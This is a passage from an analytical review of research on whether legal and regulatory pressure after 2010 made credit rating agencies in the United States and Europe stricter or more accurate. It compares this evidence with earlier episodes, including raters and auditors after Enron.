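S&P and Moody's disagreed more often after the law, although one would expect them to agree more often if both relied more on the same published accounts. Duanmu and McBrayer (2024), in *Structural Drivers of Credit Rating Uncertainty*, compared non-financial companies' ratings after the law with those from the years when raters still had their exemption. Long-term company ratings were 8.7% more likely to differ between raters, and ratings of new bonds were 12.3% more likely to differ. The average size of the disagreement also grew, by 29.8% for companies and 18.1% for new bonds. Disagreement was most pronounced for companies that had relied more on selective disclosure before the law, so Duanmu and McBrayer suspect that restricting these private conversations made raters less certain.

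Ainsworth and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation. They studied 1,468 new American bonds issued from 2006 to 2015, excluding those from financial companies and utilities. New bonds suit this question because a rater can delay a downgrade until the next earnings announcement, but not a first rating. Moody's and S&P gave different grades, known as a split rating, to 52% of the bonds issued before the law and 58% of those issued after it.

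Part of that rise comes from a change in the sample. Raters disagree more often about speculative-grade bonds, and their share of the new bonds rose from 38% to 53%. Even if the rate of disagreement within each of the study's broad rating groups had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall figure to between 54% and 56%, depending on how one draws the groups.

In regressions that allow for this, split ratings became 15 to 20 percentage points more likely for investment-grade bonds and bonds near the investment-grade line when the company had not announced earnings in the previous 30 days. There was no significant change when it had, or for bonds well below the line. Ainsworth and colleagues infer that both raters used fresh accounts when these were available, and that otherwise each rater did more research of its own and came to its own view.

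That is plausible, but independent research should make Moody's come out above S&P more often as well as below it. The raw figures show something more lopsided:

| Moody's first rating compared with S&P's | All new bonds, before and after | Bonds that S&P rated BBB to BB, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 48.0%, 42.1% | 53.2%, 41.3% |
| Moody's lower | 34.7%, 41.1% | 32.8%, 42.8% |
| Moody's higher | 17.3%, 16.8% | 13.9%, 15.9% |

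Across the whole sample, the entire increase in disagreement came from bonds that Moody's rated lower than S&P did. Near the investment-grade line, these bonds accounted for about five sixths of the increase. Moody's may have moved its threshold further than S&P did, which would not require new information. But Moody's was not stricter everywhere, since the share of bonds it rated higher than S&P did rose from 10% to 17% among those that S&P rated BBB+ or better. These figures don't separate bonds with and without recent earnings news, so they can't show whether independent research explains the increase where Ainsworth and colleagues found it.

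Their study also has something close to an unaffected comparison group, which most of this research lacks. They ran similar tests on bonds from the other six G7 countries and found no significant change, which makes a worldwide trend in credit markets a less likely cause. But the law applies to raters, not borrowers, so Moody's and S&P may have applied new habits to their foreign ratings too.

One could test whether the extra disagreement was useful by checking whether the average of the two ratings predicted default better than before. The average would be more accurate if each rater had found out different things, and less accurate if both had lost the same private source and were guessing.

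Investors did start to combine the grades. For 991 of the bonds, Ainsworth and colleagues compared the yield on split-rated bonds with the midpoint between the yields implied by the two grades. Before the law, split-rated bonds paid 23 basis points (0.23 percentage points) more than the midpoint, so investors were pricing them almost as if only the lower grade counted. Afterwards, they paid 12 basis points more. On a $500 million bond, that reduces the cost of a split rating from about $1.15 million a year to $600,000.

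The lower premium is good for borrowers, but it is weak evidence that ratings improved. As rules that counted only the lower of two grades disappeared, investors had less reason to ignore the higher grade, even if the raters worked as before. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this explanation from a change in how highly investors regarded the ratings.

### What the raters' judgement was worth

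The effect of relying less on raters' judgement depends on how good that judgement had been. For companies in trouble, it seems to have been fairly good. Bonsall, Koharki and colleagues compared Moody's ratings from 1992 to 2015 with those a model predicted from financial data, re-estimating the model every year to allow for changing standards. Over the two years before a default, the actual ratings became harsher than the predicted ones, by about one notch on average. For companies in the same industry and year that did not default within five years, the gap was much smaller and did not follow the same trend. The difference between actual and predicted ratings also helped predict how much lenders would recover.

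Bonsall, Koharki and colleagues interpret this as raters protecting their reputations. But accurate raters would also be harsh on companies that go on to default, and the contrast with the surviving companies suggests that the analysts had information that wasn't in the model. Troubled companies might have told them more, for example about restructuring plans. Bonsall, Koharki and colleagues argue against this explanation because the adjustments were more generous, and less informative about recoveries, in industries where Fitch had a larger market share. That argument depends on Fitch's market share being a good measure of how much reputation matters, which Bae and colleagues' results put in doubt.

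*Do Rating Agencies Behave Defensively for Higher Risk Issuers?* (Bonsall et al., 2022), a later study by an overlapping team, tests more directly whether raters under pressure judge better or are merely harsher. It covers 537 companies from 2003 to 2015, according to *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* (Weidner, 2022). As a company's risk of default grew, soft adjustments produced fewer false warnings and fewer missed dangers, which caution alone could not have achieved. The adjustments also better predicted losses after default and the yields on new bonds, and investors reacted more strongly to rating changes.

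The study found a likely reason: raters assigned better educated and more experienced analysts to the riskier companies. Bonsall argues that mistakes about these companies are more conspicuous and so do more harm to a rater's reputation. This is good evidence that fear of exposure can lead raters to put in more effort, as the disciplining hypothesis requires. However, the evidence comes from comparing riskier companies with safer ones, not ratings before and after the law. Reputational damage is also a different threat from a lawsuit, in which a rater may have to justify its analyst's opinion with documents.

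Some evidence suggests that the law made judgement less useful. Bozanic, Kraft and Tillet (2023), in *Qualitative Disclosure and Credit Analysts' Soft Rating Adjustments*, found that soft adjustments, unlike hard ones, draw on the qualitative information in companies' public disclosures. Downgrades were more informative for borrowers that disclosed more of this information, but the difference shrank after the law. *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?* likewise describes a loss of information as a drawback of more mechanical ratings. But it found that the gap between actual and predicted grades was still informative about credit risk, so raters had not reduced their work to a formula.

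The default results suggest that raters did better work, while their one-sided demand for evidence before upgrades suggests that they were protecting themselves. These explanations can both be true. Raters may have dropped a good deal of flattery along with some real insight, and ratings would still have improved on average if they dropped more flattery than insight. However, most of the defaults behind such an average are of companies that already had speculative grades and whose accounts often show the trouble, so the average may miss some of the lost insight.

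Private judgement matters more when a company's accounts look healthy but are wrong, as Enron's were. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Huang, Kraft and Wang, which found that private information helps raters detect fraud. A rater that sticks closely to published figures would have a good defence in court after another Enron, but it would be less likely to detect the fraud beforehand. Such cases are too rare for the default record since 2010 to show whether raters have become worse at catching them.

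## Enforcement in the United States and Europe, and ratings of European banks

The threat of penalties can make raters cautious only if they expect it to be enforced. In July 2010 the raters took one part of the Dodd-Frank Act seriously enough to refuse to work under it, and the SEC gave way. After that, the SEC seldom punished the largest raters, and when it did, it was often for how they kept records rather than how they rated. Over the same years, European lawmakers created a new supervisor for raters and a new right to sue them, and ratings of European banks fell. A debt crisis hit those banks at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether fear of penalties lowered the ratings.

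### The raters withdraw

When section 939G made raters liable as experts, S&P, Moody's, Fitch and the smaller rater DBRS withheld consent for their ratings to appear in registration statements, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

Corporate borrowers could leave ratings out, but sellers of asset-backed securities had to follow a disclosure rule described in the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). If a sale depended on a minimum rating, the seller had to disclose that rating and name the raters. Sellers could not do this without the raters' consent, so new registered offerings of these securities stopped.

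Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) recounts that Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, wrote to the SEC on 22 July, the day after President Obama signed the Act. It was about to sell $1.082 billion of securities backed by car loans. The SEC's staff replied the same day with a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement. The letter allowed sellers of asset-backed securities to omit the ratings, and Ford went ahead with the sale.

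This relief was due to end for offerings that began on or after 24 January 2011 (Hamilton, 2010), but the SEC staff extended it indefinitely in November 2010, according to Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit "No Action" Letter*. In March 2011, the Massachusetts attorney general objected that investors were losing the "duty of competence" that expert liability would have given them. The relief was still in force in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to end it (Americans for Financial Reform, *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit*, 2022).

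The threshold rule assumes that a rater must give a rating and can protect itself only by investigating or warning more. In July 2010 the raters instead protected themselves by withholding any rating that carried liability.

The raters had a clear financial reason to withhold consent rather than lower their ratings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rater earns $400,000 for a deal of Ford's size and would lose $100 million in a lawsuit if the securities failed. The fee covers the expected loss only if the chance of such a lawsuit is below 0.4%. A lower rating would reduce that chance but not remove it, and few sellers would pay for one. Withholding consent removed this liability altogether, and the raters lost little business because they could still sell ratings that reached investors outside the registration statement.

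The tactic worked because all the main raters used it. If one of them had consented, sellers could have hired that rater instead. It also helped that an SEC rule was blocking the market, so the SEC could end the freeze by waiving the rule, without any concession from the raters.

The episode is good evidence that raters will make an effort to avoid liability, at least when investors don't have to prove an intent to deceive. It is weaker evidence about the caution in corporate ratings. Raters escaped expert liability for both kinds of security, but they could not opt out of section 933, which made securities-fraud claims easier to plead. If a legal threat made corporate ratings stricter, it was more likely section 933 than expert liability.

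### Lawsuits after section 933

Section 933 seems to have led to little successful litigation in its first seven years. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, the law professor Partnoy (2017) judged that lawsuits had not been an effective way to hold raters to account, partly because raters still argued that their ratings were protected speech, an argument Section 933 left available to them.

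Investors may also have had little to sue over. They need a loss to sue, and in Dimitrov and colleagues' sample no corporate bond defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating. A shortage of cases could therefore mean that raters were careful enough to give investors no grounds for complaint, that economic conditions were favorable, or that the section was weak. Only a weak section would show that raters had no reason to fear lawsuits.

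In 2013 the Department of Justice and the District of Columbia sued S&P for defrauding investors in structured products (Jones, Alsakka and colleagues, 2022, *Regulating rating agencies*). The government accused S&P of inflating ratings and so misrepresenting the securities' risks. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, the largest American penalty of the period.

That sum showed that generous ratings could be very expensive for a rater. But the case concerned structured products from before the crisis, so the government had to rely on law older than the Dodd-Frank Act, and the settlement did not test section 933. The case also cannot explain the main study's results, because the study's sample ends in May 2012 and the government sued in February 2013.

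S&P may have expected the lawsuit. If so, part of the caution after 2010 may have come from fear of being sued over old mortgage ratings, a fear raters would have felt even without the Act. None of the before-and-after comparisons can separate this fear from the effect of the Act.

### What the SEC punished

The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists its proceedings against registered raters and their staff. Between July 2010 and January 2026, the SEC issued 30 orders, some of which were successive steps in one case. During the 22 months that Dimitrov and colleagues count as "after" the law, it issued four, all against two small raters, LACE Financial and Egan-Jones, or people connected with them. It issued its first orders against one of the three largest raters, S&P, in January 2015. Moody's followed in 2018 and Fitch in 2024.

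If Moody's, S&P and Fitch became cautious between 2010 and 2012 because they feared the SEC, they were reacting to what it might do. That is possible, since the SEC had new powers and nobody knew how it would use them. Their caution should then have faded as they learned how rarely it acted against them, but the main study ends too early to check whether it did.

The case of Egan-Jones is some evidence against the view that SEC enforcement made ratings stricter. The SEC issued orders against the firm in April 2012 and January 2013, and banned it from rating government debt and asset-backed securities. In Toscano's comparison of S&P with Egan-Jones, which covers the years to 2014, S&P became the stricter of the two, even though the SEC issued no order against it in those years. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ban did not cover corporate ratings and S&P had its own reasons to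 worry about the SEC and the Justice Department, which both acted against it later.

When Egan-Jones later applied to rate those securities again, the SEC questioned whether it had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). Section 932 sets the same standard for suspending a rater in a single class of securities. The SEC rejected the application in August 2026, and Egan-Jones outlined in response how it still hoped to register. The standard can constrain a small firm, but using it against Moody's or S&P would disrupt whole markets, so they have less reason to fear it.

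The SEC's annual examinations cover raters' procedures but not the quality of their ratings or methods. A January 2025 SEC staff report describes apparent breaches at eight of the ten registered raters. At one large rater, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. Directors of another used personal email for confidential business. A medium-sized rater failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower, and several rating committees missed the mistake.

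Earlier examinations had found similar problems. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large rater and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that all the large raters had kept inadequate records. The SEC did not name the raters it criticized in either year, so a bad report did little harm to any particular firm's reputation.

Some of the examiners' complaints could still change how analysts work. In the 2025 report, one large rater had kept no record of why it gave an asset-backed security a different rating from the one its model implied, and a medium-sized rater had not explained an adjustment outside the range in its published method. Analysts can avoid such criticism by writing down their reasons or by staying close to the model. Neither response requires lower ratings, because an analyst has to justify a departure in either direction. The examinations may therefore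 help explain why ratings came to fit companies' accounts more closely, but they don't explain well why ratings were lower than those accounts implied.

The newest orders on the list date from September 2024, when the SEC penalised six raters, including the three largest, for failing to preserve electronic messages about ratings. In PYMNTS's *SEC Says 6 Credit Rating Agencies Failed to Preserve Electronic Communications*, an SEC enforcement official says that missing records make it harder to check whether firms are meeting their obligations. No orders followed in the next sixteen months, when the SEC was doing less enforcement in general. It brought 456 actions of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, the fewest in at least 20 years, according to the law firm Sidley.

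### Partnoy's case against the regulators

Partnoy argues that regulators "thwarted Congress's intent at every turn". He has long held that ratings are valuable mainly as a "regulatory license" to reach certain investors, even if they contain little information. Congress tried to end regulatory reliance on ratings, but he finds that it remains pervasive. He also objects that the SEC did little to discipline rating agencies after its examinations found numerous failures, and that it gutted expert liability and the change to the fair-disclosure rule.

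His point about expert liability for asset-backed securities is well supported. Congress removed the raters' exemption, and the SEC's staff restored much of its effect within a day. He is also right that anonymous reports protect the worst performers.

Other parts of the case are overstated. Congress barred the SEC from judging the quality of ratings, so the SEC could hardly have punished raters for inaccuracy alone. Ending the fair-disclosure exemption also seems to have had some effect, since more downgrades came just after earnings announcements afterward. Partnoy's claim that the major raters produce "little or no informational value" is hard to reconcile with deHaan's finding that ratings put companies in nearly the right order of default risk.

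Partnoy thinks raters faced too little pressure, while Dimitrov and colleagues think the pressure made them too cautious. Both could be right if raters expected heavy penalties in 2010 and later found them light. But if the penalties never looked serious, something else must have made ratings stricter, such as damage to the raters' reputation or a slow response to the economic recovery.

### Europe's new supervisor

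Jones and colleagues describe three steps in which European lawmakers changed the rules. A regulation in September 2009 dealt with conflicts of interest and required raters to disclose their models and past performance. In July 2011 a new body, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), took over supervising raters across the European Union. Until then nobody was directly responsible for making sure that raters followed the rules, and there was much less scope for fines. In May 2013 a further regulation added disclosure requirements and a right to sue raters for damages.

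Jones and colleagues call this civil liability stricter than the American kind. Unlike the American kind, it protects borrowers as well as investors. Borrowers' right to sue should, in principle, weaken the incentive to rate too low. The effect depends largely on whether a borrower can prove that a rating was too low, which is difficult for the same reason that a false warning is hard to recognise.

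ESMA can also fine raters directly. Jones and colleagues list its fines up to June 2020:

| Date | Rater | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | DBRS | €30,000 | Governance, compliance and record-keeping |
| July 2016 | Fitch | €1,380,000 | Passing on news of coming rating actions, and weak internal controls |
| June 2017 | Moody's | €1,240,000 | How it announced ratings and disclosed its methods |
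| March 2019 | Fitch | €5,132,500 | Conflicts of interest |
| June 2020 | Scope | €640,000 | Failings in its ratings of covered bonds |

The five fines total about €8.4 million, less than 1% of what S&P paid to settle the American lawsuit. Most were for procedural faults, as in the United States.

### Lower ratings for 758 banks

Jones and colleagues studied how ratings changed under these rules, using Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings of 758 banks and other financial institutions in 27 European countries from January 2006 to June 2016. They chose financial institutions partly because these institutions had not prompted the reforms, which responded first to structured finance and later to ratings of governments.

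The study records each institution's rating every month on a 52-point scale, where a full notch is worth three points. The scale also counts outlooks, which indicate the direction a rating may move, and watches, which mean that the rater expects to decide soon. The models control for size, profitability, loan losses and other figures from the accounts.

| After the change | Odds of a worse rating | Odds of a false warning |
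|---|---|---|
| From July 2011, when ESMA took over | × 1.36 | × 1.47 |
| From May 2013, when civil liability began | × 1.51 | × 2.00 |

Both rows compare the later period with the period before July 2011, and all four estimates are statistically significant at the 1% level. A bank with a 50% chance of a speculative-grade rating before July 2011 would have a 58% chance afterwards, or 60% from May 2013.

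The study counts a speculative-grade rating as a false warning if no default, government rescue or forced merger follows within a year. This definition suits banks better than default alone, because governments seldom let them fail. But the study counts ratings every month, so a bank that spends three years at BB+ and survives adds 36 false warnings. As in the American data, the number of false warnings therefore mostly reflects how many ratings are low. The results held when Jones and colleagues lowered the cut-off to B+ or allowed two or three years for distress.

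They also measured how the share prices of 107 listed institutions moved around rating news, after subtracting the movement that the market would explain:

| Average share-price change | Before July 2011 | After | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative news | −0.60% | +0.03% | Yes |
| Downgrade alone | −0.36% | −0.22% | No |
| Negative watch alone | −1.21% | +0.72% | Yes |
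| All positive news | −0.19% | +0.12% | No |
| Upgrade alone | +0.28% | +0.66% | No |
| Upgrade without earlier notice | +0.28% | +1.65% | Yes |

Jones and colleagues conclude that downgrades became less informative and upgrades more informative. The evidence of a decline is stronger for negative news as a whole than for downgrades alone. The reaction to a plain downgrade shrank only a little, and their regression found no significant change for downgrades after July 2011. Most of the clear evidence comes from 150 watch announcements.

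The conclusion about upgrades is fragile too. In the regression, the reaction to an upgrade grew by 0.45 percentage points after July 2011. When Jones and colleagues split the later period, the increase was 1.6 points up to May 2013 and an insignificant 0.3 points afterwards. Their counts imply that the price test includes 11 upgrades between July 2011 and May 2013, so a few banks produced most of the effect. If fear of lawsuits had made raters more careful about upgrades, the effect should have grown when civil liability began.

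### Why market share matters to the argument

Lower ratings and more false warnings could come from fear of penalties or from concern for reputation. Dimitrov and colleagues treat these as one explanation, in which penalties make a damaged reputation more harmful to an agency. Jones and colleagues try to distinguish the two by adapting the American test based on Fitch's market share.

The paper uses S&P's share instead, because S&P was the smallest of the three in European bank ratings. Its share averaged between 21% and 24%, but ranged from zero in Estonia to 40% in Luxembourg. If Moody's and Fitch were protecting their reputations, they should have become strictest where S&P's share was small. A fine from ESMA costs Moody's the same regardless of S&P's share in the bank's country, so fear of fines should lower ratings everywhere.

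Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in rating levels or false warnings between the quarter of the sample with the lowest S&P share and the rest. They conclude that the new regulation, rather than concern for reputation, made the raters stricter.

Based on the published figures, the law in the United States multiplied the odds of a worse rating by a factor about 2.5 times as large where competition was weakest as elsewhere. The equivalent European figure is close to 1, and at most about 1.4 within the margin of error. For false warnings, the American figure was about 6, while the European figure is at most about 1.7 within the margin of error. Europe therefore clearly lacked a pattern as strong as the American one, but a moderate link with reputation remains possible, especially for false warnings, where the estimate is imprecise.

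A larger gap in the reasoning is that the absence of a link with market share counts against one form of the reputation hypothesis but doesn't identify fear of penalties as the cause. A rater's reputation may cross national borders. If Moody's gives a careless rating to a Spanish bank, investors may trust it less in Germany too, and it would then protect its reputation equally in both countries. A correction of inflated ratings or a response to a continent-wide crisis could also be uniform across countries.

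Fear of enforcement also doesn't explain the difference between the raters well. All three faced the same European rules, but only S&P faced the American lawsuit, so it had the most to fear. Yet false warnings rose significantly for Moody's and Fitch and not for S&P. Jones and colleagues suggest that S&P had inflated its ratings less beforehand. If so, the change looks more like a correction by Moody's and Fitch than a response to fear.

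### The euro-area debt crisis

The debt crisis is a more serious problem for the study. S&P cut Greece's rating to speculative grade in April 2010, and the crisis spread to Italy and Spain in the second half of 2011. Banks held large amounts of government debt and depended on their governments for rescue, so their condition worsened too. ESMA took over in July 2011, at almost the same time.

Jones and colleagues try to remove the effect of the crisis by giving every country its own average in every year. This accounts for differences such as Spanish banks having a worse 2012 than German ones, but it also removes nearly all of the comparison between the years before and after ESMA took over. Only 2011 has months both before and after the change, so years such as 2010 and 2012 can't be used to measure its effect.

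The estimate of 1.36 is therefore essentially a comparison between the first and second halves of 2011. When Jones and colleagues add a separate term for the months after May 2013, the estimate for July 2011 stays the same to three decimal places, as expected if it came from 2011 alone. The further increase from May 2013 likewise comes from a comparison within 2013.

A comparison within 2011 is about the worst available, because there was good reason to lower bank ratings between the spring and autumn of that year. The controls come from annual accounts, which don't show how a bank's condition changed from month to month, so if a bank's condition really did get worse, the rating agencies would seem to have become stricter.

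The counts of rating news point the same way. These figures follow from the numbers that Jones and colleagues print for the price test:

| | Negative news per month | Positive news per month | Average share-price change on negative news |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 to June 2011 | 7 | 2 | −0.60% |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 18 | 2 | −0.30% |
| June 2013 to June 2016 | 6 | 7 | +0.69% |

Negative news more than doubled when the crisis spread, then fell below its earlier level after May 2013, when investors gained a right to sue over generous ratings. Positive news more than quadrupled at that point. Raters who mainly feared such lawsuits would have issued more negative news and less positive news. A recovery could hide some caution, since ratings might have risen even faster without the threat of lawsuits. But the timing of these changes fits the crisis much better than it fits the rules.

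Caution also doesn't explain the price reactions in the last column, where prices rose after negative rating news. If investors thought that raters were issuing false warnings, they should have ignored the news and left prices unchanged. Investors may have expected something worse, or other news may have moved the shares. In either case, the average price reaction is a poor measure of what investors learned from the ratings.

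False warnings began to rise in 2010, which is again closer to the start of the crisis than to ESMA's arrival. Some of the warnings may also have been reasonable when the raters gave them. As an invented example, suppose a rater puts 100 banks in speculative grade because each has a 20% chance of failing. It should expect about 80 false warnings. If a central bank then lends to all the banks on easy terms and only 5 fail, the rater has given 95 false warnings, although its estimate was right for the conditions it faced.

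Jones and colleagues reply that their results were similar when they left out banks in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, where the crisis was worst. This helps their case, but banks elsewhere had lent heavily to these five countries and also came under pressure in late 2011. The results were also similar when the analysis included an average for each country but not for each year. That version uses the whole decade, but it no longer controls for bad years, which was meant to account for the crisis.

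They also point to research finding that ratings become more accurate in downturns, and argue that the cycle should therefore have reduced false warnings. This defence is weak because even an accurate rater will give many more low ratings when banks are in trouble, and most of those banks will survive the following year.

### Whether stronger enforcement explains the difference

Jones and colleagues suggest that their findings may differ from the American ones partly because ESMA was more active in enforcement than the SEC. Their own list of fines does not support this for the period they studied. By June 2016 ESMA had imposed one fine, of €30,000, on DBRS. Over the same years the SEC had issued ten orders against raters or their staff, and S&P had agreed to pay $1.375 billion. ESMA's larger fines all came after the sample ended.

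Raters may still have expected ESMA to be tougher. It was a new supervisor with no other record to judge it by, and it replaced a system in which nobody was clearly in charge. This expectation could have made raters cautious before the first fine, as a similar one could have in the United States in 2010. But the enforcement record does not show that the threat was greater in Europe.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the Dodd-Frank Act had affected European bank ratings. They found that the odds of a worse rating rose by a factor of 1.10 after July 2010 and 1.36 after July 2011, and concluded that the European rules had mattered much more. But their analysis gives each year its own average, so the two figures mainly reflect how ratings moved within 2010 and within 2011. The debt crisis was worse in the second half of 2011, which could explain the gap even if the two laws had the same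 effect.

The type of borrower is at least as plausible an explanation for the contrast between the two continents. Dimitrov and colleagues excluded financial companies, while Jones and colleagues studied only those. Banks are harder to analyse than most companies, and Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters were more conservative when less certain about a borrower. Jankowitsch and colleagues report that in the United States, too, bond prices reacted less to downgrades of financial companies after the law than before the crisis, but more to downgrades of other companies.

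Comparing the ratings of European industrial companies with those of European banks would help to separate the effect of the rules from that of the debt crisis, because both sets of ratings are subject to the same supervisor and the same right to sue. If fear of penalties lowered ratings, industrial companies in countries that the crisis hardly touched should also have received lower ratings than their accounts implied. If only banks did, the crisis would be the better explanation.

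## Raters, auditors and doctors under legal threat in other periods

The American and European laws both took effect during economic upheaval, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change in ratings they caused. Earlier periods and other professions can help show whether people who give warnings usually respond to a threat only by becoming more cautious. Raters had already come under pressure after Enron collapsed in 2001, as had auditors, who check companies' accounts. American doctors have long worked under the threat of lawsuits.

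### Raters after Enron

After Enron's collapse, investors complained that ratings were too slow. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not make raters easier to sue, but it ordered the SEC to study them, and more regulation looked likely. *An empirical analysis of changes in credit rating properties* (Cheng and Neamtiu, 2009) found that under this pressure, ratings became more timely, more accurate and less volatile.

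More caution alone probably would not have produced all of these changes. A rater that only lowered its threshold for downgrading would downgrade failing companies sooner, but it would also downgrade a larger number of sound companies and later have to reverse some of those downgrades. Cheng and Neamtiu conclude that raters improved their credit analysis because they feared for their reputations and market power, which would mean the raters had previously been doing less than they could.

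Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, found that after the American reforms of 2002 to 2006, raters paid by borrowers lagged less far behind raters paid by investors. This supports the finding on timeliness, and the comparison partly controls for the economy because a recovery should affect both kinds of rater, though not necessarily at the same speed.

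Ratings can become stricter and also rank borrowers better, as deHaan found for the years after 2007. The extra false warnings that Dimitrov and colleagues found after the 2001 recession are therefore consistent with the finding on accuracy.

The form of the threat may also matter. In 2002 raters mainly risked losing their privileged market position, and a rater can lose customers by being too harsh or too generous, whereas investor lawsuits penalize only ratings that are too generous. Cheng and Neamtiu's study is therefore good evidence that pressure can improve ratings, but weaker evidence that legal liability can.

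### Standards that tightened before the 2010 law

By 2010, ratings had been getting stricter for years. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* (Alp, 2013) examines corporate ratings from 1985 to 2007. Until 2002, standards tightened for investment-grade companies and loosened for speculative-grade ones. Then they tightened sharply, and by 2007 a company with unchanged characteristics would have been rated about 1.5 notches lower than in 2002. A company that merited BBB in 2002 would have fallen to between BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and BB+, the highest speculative grade.

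Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, found that ratings for companies of the same measured quality fell by about three notches between 1985 and 2009, enough to turn an A- into a BBB-. Defaults became less common over the period, so the extra strictness did not seem fully justified.

The companies most affected by the harsh grades issued less debt, held more cash and grew more slowly. They also paid lower yields than other companies with the same rating, which suggests that investors partly corrected for the harshness. The companies evidently still had reasons to borrow less, perhaps because regulations and contracts refer to the published grade. Sharma and colleagues found that low-rated companies borrowed less after 2010, which resembles what was already happening before the Dodd-Frank Act.

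Baghai and colleagues also point out that the Opp, Opp and Harris model explains inflated ratings but cannot explain this long increase in conservatism.

This earlier tightening makes it harder to attribute the later drop in ratings to the 2010 law. Three notches in 24 years is about an eighth of a notch a year. The midpoints of Dimitrov and colleagues' before and after periods are about 3.2 years apart, so a drift at that pace would lower ratings by about 0.4 notches. Their estimate of the unexplained shift after the law is equivalent to about a quarter of a notch, judging by how far the average rating moved in their sample, so the earlier trend could account for all of it.

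But two results from Dimitrov and colleagues don't fit a steady trend. A trend should produce about the same shift wherever the "after" period starts, yet they found almost no shift when they started it in July 2009. There is also no obvious reason a general trend would affect only the industries where Fitch was weak. Their evidence that something changed in 2010 therefore depends more on those two tests than on the overall drop in ratings.

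The trend toward stricter ratings may also be partly an illusion. In the subtitle of their 1998 paper *The declining credit quality of U.S. corporate debt*, Blume, Lim and MacKinlay had already asked whether the decline was "myth or reality". *The myth of tightening credit rating standards* finds that the apparent change in standards comes mostly from two variables in the models, a company's stock-market value and the volatility of its shares. Comparing each company with the average company in the economy explains ratings better and leaves little sign of growing conservatism.

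Suppose that raters grade companies by comparing them with one another, and every company's share price doubles. The grades would not change, but a model that associates higher market value with better grades would predict upgrades for every company. A researcher using that model would interpret the lack of upgrades as a tightening of standards.

Those two variables also account for most of the improvement that Dimitrov and colleagues' model predicted after the law, so anyone who uses this argument to dismiss the long trend should also doubt the estimate for 2010.

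Bond prices suggest that some of the tightening was real. Alp found that rating standards affected the yields companies paid, and that changes in the economic climate did not fully explain why standards varied. The discount that Baghai and colleagues found also suggests that investors thought some companies were safer than their grades implied. But if the whole economy becomes safer and raters keep ranking companies against one another, each grade will mean a lower risk of default than before. That counts as conservatism only if a BBB rating should stand for a fixed level of risk rather than a fixed place in the ranking.

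### Auditors' warnings that a client may fail

An auditor mainly checks whether a company's accounts are fair, but must also issue a warning, called a going-concern opinion, if there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for about another year. The client pays the auditor and can replace it, so auditors have much the same reason as raters to avoid giving bad news. After Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, auditors also had good reason to fear missing a failure.

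Such warnings are common among small companies. The *2023 Going Concerns Report* (2023) found that 43% of companies in the SEC's category for the smallest firms (1,752 of about 4,100) received one for the 2022 financial year. Most companies with a warning survive the next year, so many warnings are false even in normal times. As with ratings, changes in both kinds of error are more useful to look at than their levels.

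The first studies looked mainly at companies that failed. *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) examined 226 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Auditors were more likely to have warned about the companies they reported on after December 2001, which means they missed a smaller share of the failures. But a sample of bankrupt companies contains no false warnings, so it can't show whether auditors' judgment improved or they just issued more warnings.

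Fargher and Jiang studied financially stressed companies in general. Auditors gave these companies more warnings just after the collapses of 2000 to 2002, but the number that failed without a warning fell by only a few. Most of the additional warnings therefore probably went to companies that survived.

Myers, Schmidt and Wilkins (2013), in *An Investigation of Recent Changes in Going Concern Reporting Decisions*, counted both errors and separated the largest international accounting firms from the rest. The directions of change after 2001 were:

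| | Missed dangers | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firms | No corresponding increase | Fewer |
| Smaller firms | Fewer | More |

The smaller firms caught more of the failures and gave more false warnings, as a rater would if it lowered its threshold for giving a warning. The largest firms reduced their false warnings without missing more failures, which a change of threshold alone cannot do. They seem to have become better at telling troubled clients that would fail from those that would recover.

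This is some of the best evidence that similar pressure can affect evaluators differently. A large firm can pay for specialists and compare a struggling client with hundreds of others. It also has a more valuable reputation to protect, and possibly more to lose in court. A small firm that audits a few troubled companies may be unable to afford to judge them more accurately, so issuing a warning is the easiest way to protect itself.

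A change in clients could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose the largest firms dropped their riskiest clients after 2001 and smaller firms took them on. The largest firms would have fewer occasions to give false warnings, and the smaller firms would give more warnings, both to companies that failed and to those that survived, even if no auditor's judgement or threshold had changed. Statistical controls can allow for weakness that shows in a client's accounts, but not for everything that makes an auditor doubt the client's survival.

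### How long the caution lasted

Read and Feldmann (2010) found in *Auditor Conservatism after Enron* that auditors' extra caution was temporary. Just after Enron, auditors warned about a larger share of the companies that were heading for bankruptcy, but that share later fell back.

In *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity*, Kao, Li and Zhang reached a similar conclusion by looking at fees. An auditor that depends heavily on one client's fees has a reason to go easy on it. An earlier study by Li found no link between fee dependence and warnings in 2001, but found that by 2003 auditors were more likely to warn the clients they depended on most. When Kao and colleagues extended the data to 2011, they found little sign of this link after 2003. They think auditors were probably reacting to intense public attention, and that the reaction passed.

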